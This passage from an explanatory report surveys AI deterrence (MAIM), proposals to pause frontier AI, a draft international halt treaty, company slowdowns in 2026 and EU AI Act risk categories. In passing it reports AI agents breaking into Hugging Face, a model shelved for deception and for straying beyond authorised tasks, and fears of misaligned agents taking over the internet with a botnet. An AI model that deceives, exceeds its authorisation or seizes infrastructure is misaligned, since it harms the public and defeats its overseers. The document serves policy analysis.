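Step 1 also needs a large gap in capability. In early 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States, and Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that it might steal any model it could not match. MAIM's defenders reply that a six-month gap grows once AI takes over AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years at the old rate.

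MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a checklist of seven conditions from general deterrence theory. In practice, a state needs to see what its rival is doing, be able to damage it, make clear what it will not tolerate, and act without starting a war it does not want.

### Visibility

Frontier training still takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that capable intelligence services can learn what the laboratories are working on.

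However, the commentator Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that buildings and chips reveal only part of a project's progress. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which owed much to better algorithms, and senior US policymakers said they were surprised. An intelligence service could also make the opposite mistake and treat chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as preparation for superintelligence.

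False alarms are a serious problem even for a good intelligence service if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that a rival makes such a bid in 5 per cent of years, that the service detects 90 per cent of real bids, and that it raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. The probability that an alarm is real is:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Two alarms in three would be false, and an attack on each would usually hit a project that was no threat.

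*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the more formal objection that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In a simple game, if one state never races, its rival has no reason to sabotage it. But if the rival never sabotages, the first state gains by racing, which makes sabotage worthwhile again. The objection goes a little too far, because a game with a finite number of players and choices always has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. But an equilibrium of occasional secret races and attacks is hardly stable. The problem disappears if the rival can see each decision to race before responding, because it can then sabotage exactly when the other side races. Deterrence therefore depends on visibility more than on any other condition.

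Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to add verification, such as location-reporting chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. MIRI finds this circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when to carry out the threat until they have inspections. A threat against something easier to see could avoid this problem, though MIRI notes that it would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that misjudgements would occur in any race, but a doctrine of early attack makes each one more harmful.

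### Vulnerability

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on whether sabotage would work. Large data centres are difficult to protect from missiles, the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile, and an intruder could corrupt a model during training. Even the suspicion of hidden code might stop a government from trusting its own AI with weapons.

MIRI expects most such attacks to cause little more than delay. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that MIRI's analyst had seen, China and the United States regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

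Unreliable sabotage is a weak deterrent because a state that defies the threat risks losing its programme, which it would lose anyway by giving in (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, giving up is worth 0 and a sabotaged project is worth −10. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, defiance has an expected value of 100(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, so it is better than giving up unless *s* is above about 0.91.

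Deterrence works much better when it is combined with a credible offer of mutual restraint, because stopping then brings a reward. If an agreement under which both sides hold back is worth 40, sabotage needs only about a 0.55 probability of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that continues its bid for dominance. The state has to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which slows it down, and it has an incentive to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. These benefits are more modest than preventing the bid.

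Vulnerability also conflicts with nonproliferation. Barnett and Scher observe that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that supporters of MAIM should therefore not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Companies would have to leave a gap that only states could use. But those states could also use it to steal models, and AI is making skilled hacking available to more people.

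### Red lines

Hendrycks proposes an "intelligence recursion" as a red line. In such a recursion, thousands of AIs would carry out AI research without people, each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

MIRI describes this as about the latest point at which a state could react. Developers might also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. No obvious boundary separates a model that helps researchers write code from one that does most of their work. Capabilities also keep growing after training, as developers add tools and find better ways to use the models. Anthropic already finds this hard to judge for its own models, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

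Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Early, limited sabotage can also show a rival where the line is. These are good reasons to think some ambiguity is tolerable. But a gradual rise in the share of research done by machines may never produce an event as recognisable as an attack on a power grid.

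MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could count both, and sabotage would be more likely to succeed. Deterrence would then be a way to enforce a halt, but states would give up many benefits of AI long before anyone had built a dangerous system.

### Controlled escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to follow an escalation ladder that begins with covert interference and cyberattacks and moves to missile strikes only if those fail. Delaney's version also includes assassinating researchers and, at the top, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent. Starting with milder measures gives the other side time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

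The victim may not see an attack as limited, even if the attacker does. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotage is more dangerous than American superintelligence, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. AI infrastructure is also closely tied to the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on it could look like the start of a general war.

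Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which was also Stuxnet's target. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these cases provide little evidence about sabotage between nuclear-armed countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Unlike the builders of nuclear weapons, the leading American AI developers are private companies, whose managers might start a recursion without thinking of it as a move against China.

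### Is it likely, and is it desirable?

Hendrycks and colleagues made two claims that critics have since separated. One is that states will in fact behave this way, and the other is that they should. Delaney divides the first into three premises and gives a personal estimate for each:

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if only the US has superintelligence | 0.7 |
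| If so, it sabotages US projects enough to delay them by at least six months | 0.6 |
| If so, the US backs down instead of risking a world war | 0.6 |

The product is about 0.25. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but multiplying the estimates does not require independence, because each one already assumes that the earlier premises hold. The calculation's weakness is that the second estimate depends on the third, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. A one-in-four chance is still too high for governments to ignore, though they cannot rely on it.

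Whether they should want such a regime depends on the alternatives. Delaney compares a slowdown negotiated under threat of sabotage, a nuclear war triggered by sabotage, and an unchecked American race. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy should not. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give wary rivals a reason to accept verification, and would then be replaced by something more stable. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that prolonged deterrence could make AI itself more dangerous, because states would want systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

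The main alternative from RAND in 2026 was resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger to a belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress, and they model this approach on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

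This approach reduces the temptation to strike first, because an attack would achieve less. It also weakens the threat meant to stop a reckless project, so the approach needs another source of restraint. Under MAIM, governments would leave data centres exposed enough for a rival to disable them, while a government that follows Frelinger and Mueller would want its AI industry to survive an attack.

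## Proposals to delay or halt frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Every strategy that governments have considered depends on having enough time to carry it out. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of AI companies have proposed gaining time directly, by slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI. Their proposals differ mainly in who has to stop. This limits how long a delay can last and what people could do with it:

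| Kind of delay | Who stops | What the time is for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by one company | One developer | Repairing its own security and safeguards | Rivals overtake it, or it decides it is ready |
| Pause among leading companies | All the frontier developers | Common safety standards and outside checks | A company outside the pause catches up |
| National moratorium | Every developer in one country | Regulation, alignment research, talks with other states | Another country catches up |
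| Verified international halt | Every state able to build frontier AI | Solving alignment and preparing institutions | States agree to resume, or the agreement fails |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier. Superintelligence might be much further off, so a short national pause would not necessarily let a rival build it first.

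### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

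No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new AI company that July. Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research, but the signatories mainly wanted time for protocols and audits, which companies could have started without stronger models. OpenAI was still developing its safeguards for the Critical level when Astra reached that level three years later.

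Later proposals were for much longer delays. In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. States would first pass laws and build institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international bodies strong enough to preserve those limits despite rivalry between countries. They would develop powerful AI under human control only after completing both phases.

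The Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people after its release in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. It set no fixed length for the prohibition. It was narrower than the 2023 letter because companies could keep improving models that fell short of superintelligence. It did not specify who would judge whether a consensus existed or how close to superintelligence a developer could come.

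### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher distinguish the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. The *off switch* in their favoured scenario is the ability to monitor and restrict AI development on demand. Governments could build it and hold it in reserve. A *halt* would last until the field was justifiably confident that it could resume development without catastrophe. People who think alignment is easy may reject a halt but still want the off switch, because governments could also use it against terrorists.

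According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's response that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Neither the employees nor OpenAI asked for an immediate slowdown.

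### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, wrote out an international halt in the form of a treaty. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it, states would also have to stop activities that bring it materially closer. The draft sets these limits on training compute:

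| Arithmetic operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

Several companies had already passed the ceiling. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. They set the ceiling low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. The separate limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that were already above the ceiling in mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so states could no longer prevent people from using them, though states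 could still prevent large modifications.

To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspection. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the time they need to reach each limit is:

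10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Hobbyists would therefore be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with one small cluster would need about two years to pass the ceiling. To stop people from combining several small clusters, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are at the same site, have fast connections or work together on a task.

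States would have 120 days to find their clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay in place and in private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. To find hidden chips, states would combine supply-chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, because Scher and colleagues expect secure remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop.

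The draft also restricts research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect. It allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars and medical tools. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other powers. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Because approval would require consensus, any one member could block it and so restore the old limit, even if the technical body considered that limit dangerous.

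States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues point out that chips in known places are easier to disable, which should deter violations. The agreement ultimately depends on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM, with the same risk of escalation if the target is a nuclear power. However, inspections should make attacks based on false alarms less likely.

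Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was ready to sign such an agreement in 2025. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows, much as arms control developed. By their own argument, this gradual approach is risky because chips spread and algorithms improve each year.

Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for ending the halt. States might require alignment researchers to show several years of success and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Political leaders could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not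 be enough, so they designed the agreement to last for decades if necessary. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt even if the other thought it safe to resume.

### Slowing development in one country

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios and forecasts, published a less restrictive international plan in July 2026. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also make AI laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

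A few weeks later the group proposed four ways for the United States to begin alone:

1. *Temporary pause*: companies must spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers.
2. *Fixed shares*: they must spend, for example, at least 70 per cent on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and publish that research.
3. *Age limit*: only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier may help with AI research.
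4. *Risk cap*: independent assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, which must stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month.

The first is a stopgap. The group would then choose either the second or the third before moving to the fourth. Under the second, regulators would not have to distinguish safety research from work on new capabilities. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and have to give the results to its rivals. The age limit has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, which is also when a slowdown is most valuable.

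The AI Futures Project considers a risk cap the best of the four if assessors can assess risk well. But a monthly cap does not limit the total risk. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40 per cent after 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹) and 66 per cent after three years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁸). A slowdown that doubled the length of the dangerous period would have to cut the monthly risk by more than half to be worthwhile.

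IFP, a think tank, treats pacing as a rule that would give companies incentives to move resources into applications or safety if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Others want US law to go further, including some members of Congress who have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Company slowdowns in autumn 2026

In a September essay, Amodei, the head of a leading AI developer, backed a general slowdown. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly accelerating its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down might add a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps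 to pace AI development* lists better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing among the intended uses of that time.

Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would halt training in the near term. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which would require help from governments because antitrust law restricts such agreements. Democratic governments would then seek to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

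The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company soon expressed support. Governments were much less receptive, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), added that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and having trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a finished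 model keeps it from customers, but the company can continue the research that leads to the next one.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work fell short. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

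Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. His proposed framework also covers risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and blocking models that lack adequate safeguards.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing is good evidence that a delay took place, though not that it was as long as the company says. Amodei expects embedded evaluators to verify such commitments and compares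 these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators can report a broken promise but cannot punish the company.

### How six weeks become two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group models AI research as a feedback loop in which better AI automates more of the coding, and later more of the judgement used to choose experiments. This speeds up research and leads to better algorithms, which combine with growing computing power to produce better AI. The AI Futures Project considers METR's measurements of the length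 of coding tasks AI can complete the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when coding will be fully automated. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so its results form a wide range, of which the group reports the median.

Anthropic's delay interrupts only one part of this loop. Researchers can continue to run experiments, improve algorithms and use existing models to write code, and the new model will benefit from all this work when its training begins. A simplified calculation shows how the effect can be so small. Suppose that, without the new model, research goes 6 per cent more slowly for six weeks. The lost progress is then:

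42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The 6 per cent figure is an illustration, chosen to match the result. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the risk could fall by more than a delay of two or three days would suggest.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely affects when the technology arrives. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had found Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help.

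Waiting periods have a greater effect in the model because they apply to every new generation of AI. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Waiting period before use in AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

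Each generation helps build the next, so delaying one also delays those that follow. Even the longer waiting period would gain only months, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

### Stockpiled chips and better algorithms

The hardware overhang that a long halt might leave would also help any state that broke the agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at full speed, could pass the draft's ceiling in under three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger than the ceiling in about 12 days. Other states would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying existing chips and the factories that supply them would be safer, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. As a compromise, they let the chips remain so that people can keep using current AI. They rely on inspections and enforcement to stop states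 from using the chips to break the agreement.

Better algorithms could undermine the compute limits more gradually. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same control over capability, inspectors would have to lower the size of an unmonitored cluster at the same rate:

cluster size after *t* years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ

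It would fall below a single H100 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable, so they would restrict research as well. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, delivered roughly two years of ordinary progress at once, and an approach that needed far fewer chips could defeat the scheme.

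Restrictions on research are harder to enforce now than when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They assumed that inspectors could keep track of a limited number of skilled people, but a secret project could now give much of the work to AI agents. They foresaw part of this problem and warned that once AI can substantially automate its own development, states must control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. By late 2026, AI was already making research at Anthropic much faster. The draft would therefore probably need stricter and more intrusive rules on use.

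### Rivals who do not stop

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this objection applies to a one-sided pause, and wants Amodei to say whether a pause by every relevant party would be desirable. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still apply to such a pause but need separate support.

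Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China remained determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. A national pause would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they would have fewer advanced American models to copy or steal. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the plan leaves time for a short pause to negotiate, but not for many years of safety research unless the talks succeed.

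Any agreement would also have to be verifiable. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposed speed limit with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The draft agreement would therefore put inspectors inside data centres. A complete ban on large training runs would be easier for them to check than a speed limit, because they would only have to establish whether such a run is taking place. Under a speed limit, they would also have to judge how much the run contributes to self-improvement.

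### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A halt lasting decades might therefore lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean giving up some benefits, but reply that people could keep using existing models and develop specialised tools. This reply has become stronger as models have improved, since people would now keep access to much more useful systems. But as models improve, it also becomes more likely that states would have to restrict their use. Whether a halt is worth the lost benefits depends on how likely catastrophe is and how likely the halt is to succeed, as in the earlier comparison of national strategies.

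Governments could also abuse the powers needed to enforce a halt, since they would know where the chips are, what developers train on them and what researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That outcome depends on someone building a superintelligence that obeys its owners, whereas the monitoring powers would exist from the first day of the agreement. Scher and colleagues also propose narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. These would do little for countries outside the Executive Council, because those countries would have to accept limits on their research that only the United States and China could change.

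## Threat categories in European Union law, 2021 to 2026

An international halt would need a legal definition of the models it covers. The European Union (EU) has already written one for a milder purpose, supervising companies that go on developing AI. Researchers can leave the edges of a category vague or put one incident into two categories at once. Lawmakers have less freedom, because a company must be able to find out whether it has to obey. A legal category has to settle four matters that an analytical one can leave open:

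- *Coverage*: which companies and models have duties, and from what moment.
- *Harm*: which effects count, and how large they must be.
- *Proof*: what evidence puts a model in the category, and who has to produce it.
- *Responsibility*: who must reduce the risk, and which authority can compel them.

### Definitions that serve a regulator

In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. People define AI to build it, study its effects on society or regulate it, and a definition that works for one purpose may fail for another. Engineers may want a definition based on a system's design, but Maas thinks that definitions based on capabilities and social effects are usually more useful to regulators. Courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may not be what the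 drafters intended, so a judge might read "frontier AI" quite differently from the researchers who coined it.

Maas warns of "governance misspecification". Lawmakers often regulate an easily identified proxy for the danger they care about, and the law fails if the proxy stops matching that danger. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. Officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries.

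A companion review, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, divides research into work that clarifies problems, identifies options or recommends priorities. Threat catalogues mostly clarify problems. A legislature also has to pick an option and give somebody the authority to carry it out, often before anyone fully understands the technology.

### From uses to models

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by intended use. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants. Chatbots would have to disclose that they were machines, and most other uses would carry no new duties. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept these tiers. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), Article 5 lists the prohibited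 practices, Annex III lists the high-risk categories, and Articles 9 to 15 set out the essential requirements.

A general-purpose model does not fit these tiers, because customers can use the same model to write poems, rank job applicants or look for flaws in software. The problem became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. They added a scheme for the models themselves, based on capability:

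| | Tiers based on use | Scheme based on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that supply or use AI systems for listed purposes | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Harm | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights from that use | Large-scale harm linked to the models' most advanced abilities |
| Proof | The system's intended purpose is on a list | Training compute above a threshold, or other evidence of capability |
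| Responsibility | The company, supervised mainly by national authorities | The provider, supervised by the Commission's AI Office |

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the bans began to apply in February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules on general-purpose models, though newer, therefore took effect before much of the older scheme.

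The Act treats models and systems differently, so it matters where a model ends and the product around it begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) tries to draw this boundary and notes that even Maas's long list defines neither "model" nor "system".

### Systemic risk

The capability scheme depends on the term "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has three parts:

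1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models.

Unlike OpenAI's framework or the Delphi study's scale, the definition contains no number of deaths or sum of money. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, which makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain category. The flexibility lets the Commission respond to threats that nobody listed in 2024, but it also means a company cannot work out in advance how much harm is "significant".

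The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Suppose a model released in 2025 can help a novice make a known pathogen, and much stronger models appear in 2026. The older model no longer meets the definition, but it is as useful to the novice as before. Company thresholds avoid this problem because they describe a fixed ability.

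### Ways into the category and out of it

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, a model belongs to the category if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute first.

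Evaluating every model would be slow, so the Act has a shortcut. If the cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. This is ten times the ceiling in the halt agreement that MIRI's researchers drafted. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, running at full speed, would pass it in about 28 hours:

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁵ seconds

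A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission. It can argue at the same time that, because of its specific characteristics, the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the argument is sufficiently substantiated (EY, 2025). The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require such arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

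The Commission can designate a model that its provider never reported. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. Under these rules, as published by Hannes Snellman, the Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

### Compute as a first filter

The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with these rules, objected that the threshold would soon cover too many models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and set up a fast way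 for providers to contest the presumption.

Capable models can also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 took less than half the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as MIRI's researchers assumed, a developer who needed 10²⁵ operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later (10²⁵ ÷ 3²).

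Addressing these two complaints would require opposite changes to the threshold. It would have to rise to keep the category close to the frontier, as the Act's definition seems to require, and fall to keep models with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2024 under supervision. No single number can do both, because the leading models use ever more compute while older abilities take less and less to reproduce.

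Defenders of the threshold can answer that it is only a first filter. Developers plan their training compute and can count it, so they know early whether they will have duties, whereas many of a model's abilities become apparent only in testing. *Recital 111* of the AI Act describes compute as one approximation of capability and 10²⁵ floating-point operations as an initial threshold. Providers can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

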